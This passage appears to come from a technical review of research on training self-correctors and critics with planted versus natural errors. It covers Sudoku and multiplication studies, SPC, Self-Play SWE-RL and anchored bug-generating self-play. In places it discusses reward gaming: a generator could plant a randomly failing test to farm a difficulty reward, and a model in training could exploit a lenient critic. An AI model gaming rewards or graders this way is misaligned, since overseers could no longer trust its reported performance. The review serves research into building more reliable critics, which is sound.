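In the leftmost column of the first addition, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9, but the planted error changes the 9 to 10. The training loss excluded the planted step so that the model wouldn't learn to make the mistake, but the model still saw that step when predicting the recognition and the correction. For comparison, the researchers trained a matching version of each model on correct examples only.

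### How closely the errors matched

Wu and colleagues designed the planted errors by looking through mistakes made by models trained on correct examples, and settled on six kinds for multiplication. Half of the errors planted in addition steps were carry errors like the one above, and the rest changed one or two digits or shifted the answer slightly. They tuned the proportions to get the best final accuracy from a separate model, Gemma 2.

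They then checked whether the generator's errors matched the twin's. For each model, they took 100 of the twin's solutions that contained a calculation mistake and cut each one just before the first mistake. The generator produced 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. At least one reproduced the twin's mistake exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

These figures show that the generator missed few natural mistakes, but they reveal little about how often it produced each one. A wrong answer with a 1 in 3,000 chance would turn up at least once in 10,000 attempts about 96% of the time. Better evidence of a match is that the generator had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact mistake in about 70% of Qwen's cases and 30% of Gemma's. Under the generator's settings, only carry errors could be that likely, so at least those shares of the natural mistakes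 must have been carry errors.

### What happened on natural errors

To test the trained models, the researchers cut solutions just after the first error and let the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model admitted a mistake in the next step, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the twin, not the trained model.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
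|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The models often recognised an error but failed to fix it. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of these failures, it repeated the original wrong answer. Changing the randomness of the models' output made little difference, and neither did giving the recognition and correction steps more weight in Qwen's training.

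Final accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

The fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku is the most striking result, but the researchers checked whether planted errors matched natural ones only for multiplication. Half of the planted Sudoku errors were invalid moves, and half filled a cell whose digit wasn't yet certain. A different balance of these two kinds among the natural errors can't explain the fall, because a model that recognises 94% of an even mix must recognise at least 88% of each kind. The natural errors may still have differed from the planted ones within each kind.

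### Matching the error but not its context

The check on multiplication also had a gap, since it didn't test where the generator would place errors. The researchers cut each solution just before a natural mistake and tested only whether the generator could then produce the matching wrong answer. In training, the generator chose where to place errors at random.

Qwen's twin solved 92% of the multiplication problems, and each solution has seven calculations. If all seven are equally hard, the twin gets each one right roughly 98.8% of the time (0.988⁷ ≈ 0.92). About 99 in 100 planted errors would then fall on a calculation the twin could do, while every natural error falls on one it got wrong.

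Suppose a model finds 9872 + 86380 easy but struggles with 47368 + 52640, where each carry causes the next. The table gives invented probabilities for what the model would write if it did each sum itself.

| Sum | Correct answer | Carry error | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9872 + 86380 | 96252: 98% | 106252: 1% | 1% |
| 47368 + 52640 | 100008: 40% | 90008: 50% | 10% |

The model can catch the carry error in the easy sum just by comparing it with what it would have written. This comparison would catch nearly all randomly placed errors, so training on such errors would reward it. It fails on the hard sum, where the model would have written 90008 itself. Even if the model flags a mistake there, it has to redo the sum and may well get 90008 again, which would explain the repeated wrong answers.

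Nobody has shown that the models learned this habit. Qwen also recognised 78% of the natural errors in multiplication, far more than it would have through this habit alone, unless the trained model often disagreed with its twin.

Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that training has to target the mistakes a particular model makes in context. But they also found that more complex ways of choosing where to plant errors didn't improve correction, which is some evidence against this view. They don't describe those methods, which may not have aimed at steps that the model found hard. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) takes the idea further. It argues that random errors waste training on mistakes the model wouldn't have made, and it trains the model on errors the model produces by taking a step itself.

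### Other possible explanations

Perhaps the natural errors were just harder. That probably explains most of Llama's result on multiplication, since its twin solved only 2% of the problems and a model that can't multiply can't correct a product. It explains the Sudoku result less well, because Qwen missed most natural errors even though checking a move is much easier than finding one. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, found signs that both the difficulty of an error and whose error it is matter. All three models it examined caught a weaker model's errors more easily, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worst at rejecting wrong answers when they were its own.

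The training method could also explain the failure. Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they didn't train any models with it for comparison. Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with rewards, and it normally lets a model learn from its own mistakes. A developer can make either change without the other. For example, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes DAgger, an older method in which the learner acts, gets into difficulty, and then imitates what an expert would do there. In theory, the learner's errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task, while under ordinary imitation they can grow with the square of the length.

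Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, also used supervised training on a model's own failures, this time successfully. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model explored partial solutions to 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, an exact checker marked the failed moves, and training taught the model to return to an earlier position. It solved 82% of puzzles of mixed difficulty, compared with 65% after training on correct solutions alone. A fresh copy trained once on all the collected examples solved only 69%, which hints that the failures should come from the model as it currently is. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where practice on current failures worked 3.91% better than practice on failures saved from the start.

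Beresnev and colleagues' system also hid abandoned moves and left a note about them, so the source of the errors may not be the only reason for its success.

Reinforcement learning on planted errors helped less when the errors were natural. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (*Pigeonholing*, 2026) rewarded models for answering correctly after randomly chosen wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, these models beat models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 6 to 16 percentage points when shown three planted wrong answers. When shown their own earlier attempts instead, they were at most 2 points ahead by the third attempt. However, some of those attempts were already correct, which left less room for improvement.

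Training on a model's own errors can also fail. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on checked corrections of their own mistakes. The models learned to predict the corrections but got no better at recovering from errors when they wrote freely. This was a pilot, but it is evidence against the idea that planted errors lack only natural context.

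Supervised training on planted errors sometimes helps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye (2024) included wrong steps followed by corrections in a model's initial training on synthetic mathematics problems. The model became more accurate than one trained on the same amount of error-free data. Wu and colleagues introduced their errors only after their models had finished general training.

Model size is harder to rule out. In *NeuroProlog* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model repaired 92.7% of its failed programs after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning cut an 8-billion-parameter model's repair rate from 70.7% to 24.1%. But Beresnev and colleagues trained a model half that size, and it learned to recover. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble with its own errors also suggests that size alone wouldn't solve the problem.

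### What carries over to critics

The self-correctors had to interrupt their own work, a handicap critics don't have. This can't explain why they did worse on natural errors than on planted ones, because both kinds appeared in the model's own unfinished solution. Tsui also removed 76% of the handicap by fine-tuning on just 5,306 examples containing corrections. But that test used planted errors, so it provides little evidence about errors the model makes itself.

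A critic can share those beliefs even when it judges finished work, especially if it comes from the same base model as the author. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six. Each judgment took place in a fresh conversation that didn't identify which model had written the answer. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would then accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

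When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first attempt, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models are similarly lenient towards wrong solutions from models of the same family.

Giving the judge the right answer doesn't necessarily help. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models a worked solution and asked whether partial solutions were correct so far. The models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, although with the same help they could usually continue from an error to a valid solution. (Unreadable replies counted as failures, which lowers these figures somewhat.)

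A critic is most at risk when it shares the weaknesses of the model that wrote the work and its training errors match natural ones in kind but are planted in random places. It will probably score well on other planted errors but miss the natural ones that both models accept as correct. Using a critic from another model family should reduce this risk. A developer could also sample a model several times at each step and, where the samples disagree, plant one of the model's own wrong answers.

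CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs and did well on natural ones, so the study doesn't show that planted errors are bad training for critics in general. CriticGPT's contractors checked their bugs against a critic, so many of the bugs were probably ones the critic was bad at catching. Random placement rarely produces such bugs.

### Separating context from difficulty

Natural errors tend to fall on steps that a model can't do reliably, and they tend to be wrong answers that the model favours. An experiment could separate these two properties by planting different errors in the same hard steps. In 47368 + 52640, for example, the developer could keep the difficulty of the sum the same and plant either 90008, which the model favours, or 100108, which it almost never gives.

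Three critics would start from the same model and train on equal numbers of errors with equally good explanations. The first would train on favoured wrong answers at hard steps, the second on rare wrong answers at the same steps, and the third on errors at random steps. All three would then review natural errors in finished solutions. If rare wrong answers worked as well as favoured ones and both beat random placement, practice on hard steps would be enough. If only the favoured ones helped, the critic would need to train on errors it was inclined to believe.

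As in Jin and colleagues' design, the test should also include natural errors from a second model that fails equally often on the same steps. If a critic caught those errors but missed ones typical of its own base model, its mistaken beliefs would be the problem, since the steps were equally hard for both models.

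## Choosing how hard the planted errors should be

In reinforcement learning, a planted error is most useful when the current critic catches it in some attempts and misses it in others. The useful range of catch rates is wide, and there is little evidence for aiming at one exact level of difficulty. Making errors too hard is riskier than making them too easy, because many of the planted errors that a critic never catches may not actually be errors.

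### Why some attempts have to fail

Suppose a critic reviews the same faulty program four times, earning a reward of 1 for each critique that identifies the planted error and 0 for each that doesn't. The formula given earlier scores each critique by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean. If two of the four critiques succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The successful critiques get +1 and the others −1, so training favours the successful ones. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every critique gets zero. (Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) As *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out, such a group produces no update.

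If the critic catches an error with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group of *G* attempts has mixed results is

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Chance of catching the error | Mixed groups of four | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 34% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

*ThinkPrior* (2026), a method for choosing training problems, aims for the middle of this range. It also shows that a group of attempts with one success carries as much total signal as an evenly split one. A hard error therefore teaches the critic no less than a medium one when the critic catches it, but the critic needs more attempts to catch it.

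Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to groups split evenly between successes and failures. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes the signal as proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 5%. It offers this as an intuition rather than a proof, and bases its 50% target on experiments.

These limits matter less when a critic is trained by imitation. It can learn from an error it has never caught if the training set includes a good critique of that error, so imitation can start the critic on errors that are too hard for reinforcement learning. CriticGPT's rule that a critic had to miss each bug at least once in three attempts excluded easy bugs but not hard ones.

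As the critic trains, an error that it used to catch half the time may become too easy, so a fixed set of errors gradually stops being useful. One response is to train the error generator alongside the critic.

### How SPC trains a generator against a critic

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic). They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct step of a solution into a wrong one. The other, the critic, reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then writes a short critique and judges whether the step is correct.

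A game between them works like this:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and software picks one of its steps at random.
2. The generator chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step.
3. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The planted step counts only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewritten version.
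4. The critic judges the planted step. If it catches the error, the critic gets +1 and the generator −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

The generator also loses if its step fails the test in stage 3. A generator trained without this penalty defeated the solver with only 12.1% of its steps, whereas with the penalty the share rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds of training. The critic also judges correct steps, so it can't win by objecting to everything.

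The test in stage 3 selects errors that matter without human labels. But it discards real errors that the solver corrects, and it may accept a true statement that leads the solver into an unproductive approach.

Both players first learned from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 model-written steps that people had labelled as correct or not. The generator trained on 13,000 examples of turning a correct step into a wrong one that a model had written at the same point, so SPC's planted errors began as imitations of natural ones. The critic trained on 21,800 critiques whose verdicts agreed with the human labels.

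### What SPC's critic gained

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural errors from *ProcessBench*, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. It scored 70.8% before the games, 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two.

The first round offers some support for mixed results. The critic wrote four critiques of each planted step, and the team trained it on successes and failures for the same step. Without this pairing, it reached only 75.0%. (SPC compares each reward with the average over all samples, so a group with identical results wasn't completely useless.)

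The second round initially went wrong. The improved generator played the improved critic and won only 13.2% of the games. Training a critic on these games and those from the first round lowered the score to 72.0%. The team then had the improved generator play the original critic, and it won 32.5% of the games. Retraining the original critic on the games from both rounds produced the score of 77.7%.

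Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to balance, comparing it to learning chess from opponents of similar strength. Their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. If all the planted steps were equally hard, 43% of groups of four would have mixed results at a win rate of 13.2%, compared with 78% at 32.5%. But the average win rate alone doesn't determine how many groups are mixed. If a generator won 13.2% of its games because a few steps always fooled the critic and the rest never did, no group would be mixed.

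A shortage of signal would also explain a lack of improvement better than a drop of almost five points. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the drop. Even after the repair, the second round may have added little. It scored 0.9 points higher than the first round on a test of 3,400 steps, where chance alone typically moves a score by about 0.7 points.

Results on two other tests show what kind of improvement the critic made. One test uses held-out steps from PRM800K, and the other, DeltaBench, contains natural errors from reasoning models' long solutions.

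| | PRM800K: errors caught | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 74.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 45.9% |
| After one round | 86.1% | 59.4% | 49.3% | 68.4% |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 68.2% |

On DeltaBench, the average of the two columns rose from 54.9% to 60.5% entirely because the critic raised fewer false alarms; it also caught fewer errors than before. Someone reading the critic's comments might welcome the change, since precision on this balanced test rose from 54% to 62%. But it would do more harm than good in a critic that supplies reward, because a model in training could exploit the extra misses. On PRM800K, the critic improved at both tasks, but mostly at accepting correct steps. Chen and colleagues don't split the *ProcessBench* scores this way, so fewer false alarms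 may explain part of that gain too.

SPC also didn't control for the source of the errors. The two rounds supplied about 13,200 training examples for the critic, but no other critic was trained on as many additional human-labelled steps, although PRM800K had plenty of unused ones. SPC therefore shows that adversarially planted errors can improve a critic's judgement of natural work, but not that they do so better than natural errors.

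Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, compared a similar game with a baseline they call "hard negatives". Their generator receives a reward of 1 for an error that a step-scoring model misses, 0 for one it catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. When the trained scorers guided a large solver, its accuracy across five problem sets averaged 83.3% with the game and 80.0% with the baseline. This supports training the generator, but it measures the solver's accuracy, not how many errors the scorer caught. Their labels are also less certain than SPC's. Software labels each step by comparing features such as its numbers and nouns with those in a reference solution, so it could mark an unusual but correct step as an error.

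*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) selects for difficulty more aggressively. The generator writes eight faulty answers to a problem, and the error finder trains on the one that earned the generator the highest reward. They report accuracy 16.8% to 31.4% above baselines such as GPT-4o. However, their error finder also sees the correct answer, so it can find errors that a critic without the answer might never catch.

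### A reward for difficulty in Self-Play SWE-RL

SPC rewards its generator whenever the critic fails, so an error that no critic could catch earns full marks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a project led by researchers at Meta, tries to avoid this. A single 32-billion-parameter model learns both to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. It makes eight attempts to repair each bug. If *s* is the share that succeed, the reward for planting the bug is

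- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

A bug that one attempt in eight repairs earns 0.775, while one that half the attempts repair earns 0.1. But aiming for one in eight is risky, because there is a 34% chance that all eight attempts fail. For a bug with a true repair rate of *p*, the expected reward works out as

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

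This is highest when *p* is about 0.26, close to the paper's own estimate of around 0.2. At 0.26, about 90% of groups have mixed results, so the repairer still gets a signal from most bugs.

The model solved 10.4 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than before training, and it beat a version trained on human-written bug reports and tests. But the difficulty reward contributed almost nothing, since the results were nearly as good when the researchers replaced it with a simple reward for passing the automatic checks. They suggest that the model can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number, and that bugs outside the useful range waste computing time without doing harm.

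The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. When the researchers just asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes such as turning a 0 into a 1, and training on these gave the worst results. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and mixing these removals with reversals of past code changes worked best. In the *SWE-smith* experiments, how the bugs were made also made a difference, but their estimated difficulty didn't.

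Training only on repairing bugs saved from earlier runs gave worse results than training on both planting and repairing bugs. This may be because the saved bugs had become too easy, or because planting bugs is itself good practice.

The paper warns that a capable enough model could earn the difficulty reward without planting anything useful. It could write a test that fails at random, with the failure probability set to give the ideal repair rate. Or it could keep making one kind of problem longer, like teaching arithmetic only through longer and longer multiplications. The second strategy is a form of drift that a difficulty score can't detect, because the score stays perfect throughout.

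Self-Play SWE-RL also creates difficulty by turning failed repairs into new bugs. It applies a failed repair to the faulty code and presents the result as a new problem, which the paper calls a higher-order bug. Each one therefore comes from a bug that at least one attempt failed to fix. The system doesn't build further bugs on top of these, to avoid near-duplicates. None of the paper's three ablations removes the higher-order bugs, so their contribution is unknown. They would be an easy source of natural errors for training a critic, though always in code that was already faulty.

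### What earlier experiments with people found

Before language models could plant good errors, researchers paid people to write examples that fooled a model. The two controlled studies mentioned earlier tested this practice and reached different conclusions. Both studies trained models by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

Kaushik and colleagues had 741 people write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool one of two models and earned a bonus for each success, while others wrote ordinary questions without a model. The researchers then built training sets of equal size from questions about the same passages. On three adversarial tests, one model gave exact answers about 6 to 10 percentage points more often after training on questions that had fooled BERT, an older language model, than after training on ordinary ones. But BERT itself did significantly better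 on 9 of 12 other tests after training on ordinary questions.

They also separated the effect of trying to fool the model from the effect of succeeding. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT's share of exact answers was:

- 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it
- 30.3% after training on a random selection from the same writers
- 35.1% after training on ordinary questions

The random selection usually did better than the questions that fooled BERT on other tests too. One reason may be that keeping only the questions that fooled the model narrowed the range of topics. Among 1,130 held-out questions of each kind, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 in the random selection and 50 among those that fooled BERT. The model was probably good at dates, so writers rarely earned a bonus for asking about them. A developer who keeps only the errors a critic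 misses can narrow the range of errors in the same way.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* tested whether more rounds would help. People wrote statements about ten passages, and models learned to judge whether a passage implied a statement. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds.

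Ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds, which agrees with the findings of Kaushik and colleagues. By the end, the model trained on statements aimed at the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, and the model trained on statements aimed at a fixed model fell in between. The adversarial statements were more varied and contained fewer clues that gave away the answer. A classifier that saw only the statement, without the passage, guessed the answer 75% of the time for ordinary statements and 70% for adversarial ones. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

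The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because neither found a general benefit outside the conditions in which its data was collected. The later one tested models on new statements about the same ten passages. On two standard tests with other material, all three kinds of training gave similar results. The number of rounds also matters, because when a model learns from each round, old tricks stop working and writers have to find new ones. This can restore some of the variety that selection removes.

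The later study also checked labels more thoroughly. At least three other people labelled each statement, and the researchers kept a statement only if all three agreed or, after two more people labelled it, four of the five agreed. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about 20% of the questions. Neither study tested whether label checking affected the results, but it matters more when people select examples for difficulty.

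### Why the hardest examples contain the most wrong labels

A planted change isn't always an error. Replacing "<" with "≤" does no harm if the two values can never be equal. A good critic won't report the change, but will be marked in the training record as having missed an error.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 planted changes are harmless but still labeled as errors. A critic that catches 80% of the 950 real errors and correctly ignores the harmless changes will miss 190 real errors and appear to miss 50 more. Adversarial selection keeps only these 240 misses, which raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 21%. If the critic catches 95% of the real errors, the share rises to 51%. Adversarial selection therefore gets less reliable as the critic gets better, unless the labels improve too.

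Planted steps that were actually sound might have contributed to SPC's bad second round. If 5% of the planted steps were sound and the critic accepted them all, they would make up 38% of its misses at a generator win rate of 13.2%, but only 15% at 32.5%. Training on these mislabeled steps would teach the critic to object to correct ones. Chen and colleagues don't report checking whether the planted steps were actually wrong.

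In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated pairs of yes-or-no questions about photographs from existing image annotations and collected the pairs a model seemed to get wrong. They checked 100 of these apparent failures by hand and found that 45 were clear model errors, 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous.

Training on unchecked failures lowered the model's accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled pairs from 87.4% to 80.8%. For negative statements about absent objects, such as a question asking whether a picture without a toaster has no toaster, accuracy fell from 88% to 4%. When three other models first checked the labels, training raised overall accuracy to 92.4%.

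Software repair has the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real projects. AI agents checked each suspected bad test by writing an alternative fix that followed the bug report and running the test on it. In a training sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

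Most of the impossible tasks did little harm, because every attempt failed and gave no training signal. Flawed tasks that some attempts passed and others failed were worse. In one, the bug report asked for a warning about an outdated feature, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence earned reward. Training then favoured guessing the wording over fixing the problem.

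Choosing tasks by difficulty can't remove such cases. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved would have removed 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that flawed tasks produced. Averaged over two benchmarks, the model improved by 1.4 points when trained on the original tasks, 0.9 points when trained without the unsolved tasks, and 3.9 points when trained on audited tasks of matched difficulty.

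These models repaired code, but a similar fault can affect a critic's training. A grader who knows only about the planted bug may reject a critique that reports an older one. The developer would then think the planted bug was hard to find, when in fact the grader had scored the critique wrongly.

It therefore makes sense to check labels before measuring difficulty. For code, a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version usually shows that the change did harm. Where no test exists, other models can judge the work without seeing the label, but they will also discard some of the best material. Qi and Wang's final panel rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels in the hand-checked sample, along with a third of the genuine model errors.

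If the critic never catches a planted error, a developer could tell it where the error is supposed to be. This adapts another idea from the SWE-Gym audit, in which Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to some of the bug reports, and the model then solved those tasks in an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight. If the critic can show that the work is wrong once it has the location, the error is probably real and suitable for training by imitation. If it still can't, a person should look at the example before anyone trains on it.

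## Keeping adversarially generated errors close to real ones

A planted error can be correctly labelled and suitably hard without resembling anything a programmer or a model would write. A generator that earns reward only for difficulty may drift towards such errors as it trains. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found signs of this drift in a bug generator and countered it with a small reference set of bugs from the sources they cared about. This anchoring raised the share of test bugs their model could repair from 29.1% to 36.1%, with the largest gains on natural errors. But the generator still earned reward for difficulty, so the result favours bugs that are both hard and plausible over bugs that are only hard.

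### How the generator and fixer train each other

Choi and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in two roles. The generator receives a programming task with a correct solution and may edit the solution in any way. The fixer receives the task, the edited program and the output of the failed tests, and writes a corrected program.

For each task the generator writes four bugs, and the fixer makes four attempts at each valid one. A bug is valid if the program runs but fails at least one test. The generator's reward is

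- −1 if the bug is invalid
- 1 if between 25% and 75% of the repair attempts succeed
- −0.2 if all of them succeed or all of them fail

With four attempts, any mix of successes and failures falls in the middle range, so the generator earns full reward for exactly the bugs that give the fixer a training signal.

Unit tests can confirm that a program is broken, but not that anyone would have broken it that way. Take the function that returns the sorted elements two lists share. A generator could add these lines before the end:

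```
    if len(shared) % 5 == 3:
        shared.reverse()
```

A test with three shared elements would confirm the bug, yet nobody trying to write this function would include those lines.

As intended, the generator's bugs became harder for a fixed copy of the fixer, and the fixer got better at repairing bugs from a fixed copy of the generator. On bugs from other sources, the fix rate rose early in training and then declined, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues attribute the decline to drift, but the examples they print come from the untrained and the anchored generators, so they don't show what the drifted bugs looked like.

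### The two anchors

The reference set contained 900 bugs, split equally among four sources. The test bugs came from the same sources but from different programming tasks.

The first anchor is a reward for resembling these references. Software works out the edit that turns the correct solution into the faulty program, and an embedding model converts the edit into a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar edits. The similarity *s* is the average closeness to the five nearest reference edits, on a scale from 0 to 1. A valid bug then earns

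difficulty reward + 0.2 × clip(*s* − *B*)

where clip cuts off extreme values and *B* is a running average of the generator's recent similarity. After each training step,

new *B* = 0.99 × old *B* + 0.01 × average *s* in the current batch

If *B* is 0.6, two bugs of suitable difficulty with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 earn 1.02 and 0.98. A bug that the fixer always repairs can't earn more than 0, however closely it resembles the references.

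The similarity reward has more influence than its weight of 0.2 suggests. Training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each task's four bugs, so if all four are suitably difficult, only similarity determines which become more likely. For example, rewards of 1.02, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.98 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Subtracting *B* makes no difference in such a group unless clipping takes effect, because it lowers all four rewards equally. It matters when some bugs are invalid, because without it every valid bug would get a bonus whose size depended on the embedding model's scale.

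The second anchor randomly replaces some generated bugs with reference bugs for the same task, and only the fixer learns from these. When the researchers updated the generator in these cases too, the average fix rate fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

### Which of the test bugs are natural

To test the fixer, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, which pairs the same 127 Python tasks with faulty programs from four sources. For the "Human" set, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution, imitating developers' mistakes such as wrong constants and missing edge cases. For "Human-Edited LM", they edited a wrong answer from GPT-5 mini but kept it wrong. The other two sets contain unedited failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

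Only these last two sets consist of natural errors. The Human bugs were planted, and the Human-Edited bugs are natural errors that someone deliberately changed.

| Training | Human | Human-Edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Untrained generator, reference bugs mixed in | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Self-play without anchors | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
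| Self-play with both anchors | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |
| Both anchors, human references only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Both anchors, model references only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.4% |

(The paper's text gives 30.8% as the untrained model's score on Human bugs, but that is its Human-Edited score, and only 58.3% fits the average. The paper also seems to have swapped the averages in the last two rows, which here follow from the four scores beside them.)

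Choi and colleagues write that self-play without anchors got worse on human-authored bugs. However, it declined from an early peak, and its score in their main results is still above the untrained model's. People also planted those bugs. On the two sets of natural errors, unanchored self-play ended slightly ahead of the untrained model. The study is therefore weak evidence that drift harms performance on natural errors.

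On the two natural sets together, the fixer repaired 27 of 254 bugs without anchors and 54 with them. Nearly all of that gain came from the Qwen-7B errors. On Human bugs, anchoring gained less than two out of 127. The fixer started from the same model that produced the Qwen-7B errors, so it got better at repairing mistakes typical of its own base model.

Better general programming ability doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers trained the model to write solutions rather than repair them, it solved 31.8% of tasks, up from 21.7%, but repaired slightly fewer natural errors than before.

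The size of the gain is less certain. In a separate table, unanchored self-play averages 20.9%, not 29.1%, with a Human score of only 31.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The main scores may come from checkpoints saved before the worst of the decline, because the team chose checkpoints using a validation set. With another base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, anchoring led by a similar margin, 30.5% to 21.6%. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs, the lead shrank to 1.6 points (60.3% to 58.7%). Much of the benefit may therefore be limited to the sources in the reference set.

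### What the anchors contributed

Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average fix rate only from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%. Using both raised it to 36.1%, a gain about three times the sum of the separate gains. Choi and colleagues suggest that the similarity reward keeps the generated bugs close to real ones, while mixing ensures that the fixer continues to train on realistic bugs.

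A more specific reason may be how similarity is measured. A bug only has to be close to its five nearest references, so a generator could score well by repeatedly imitating one kind of reference bug. Mixing would then supply the other kinds. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the paper gives no margins of error for these four averages.

Supervised training on the reference bugs alone left the average fix rate at about 21%, lower than the untrained model's. The bugs seem to have been more useful for steering the generator than as training examples.

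Restricting the generator to a fixed list of small edits, as in mutation testing, didn't work either. That version of self-play averaged 23.4% and repaired only 3.9% and 3.1% of the natural errors. Such edits leave out most of the mistakes models make, even though each edit may look plausible on its own.

The choice of references somewhat affected what the fixer learned. Human references gave the best result on Human bugs, and model references did better than human references on model errors. But the mixed set did better on model errors than the model-only set, by 10 bugs on one source and 5 on the other. If matching the target were all that mattered, the model-only set should have done better. Variety may have helped, though differences this small could be partly chance.

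Fifty references were enough to improve results, and larger sets helped more, mainly on the natural errors. A developer could collect and check fifty errors by hand.

Resemblance to real bugs doesn't account for the whole gain. The anchored generator's bugs became more like the references, but the anchored fixer still did better when Choi and colleagues compared tasks on which the two generators' bugs were about equally similar to real ones. Similarity is also a rough measure of realism here, because the "edit" for a natural error is the difference between two programs written independently, and much of that difference is harmless. The reward may therefore encourage larger rewrites. In one example in the paper, the task is to save a bar chart for each name in a list. The untrained generator planted one simple error, while the anchored generator's version failed to remove duplicate names,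 handled errors wrongly and returned the wrong value.

Every version of the experiment that rewarded similarity to reference bugs also rewarded difficulty, so the study can't show that realism can substitute for difficulty. It shows that rewarding similarity can help when the generator is already rewarded for producing bugs of medium difficulty.

### Other ways to limit drift

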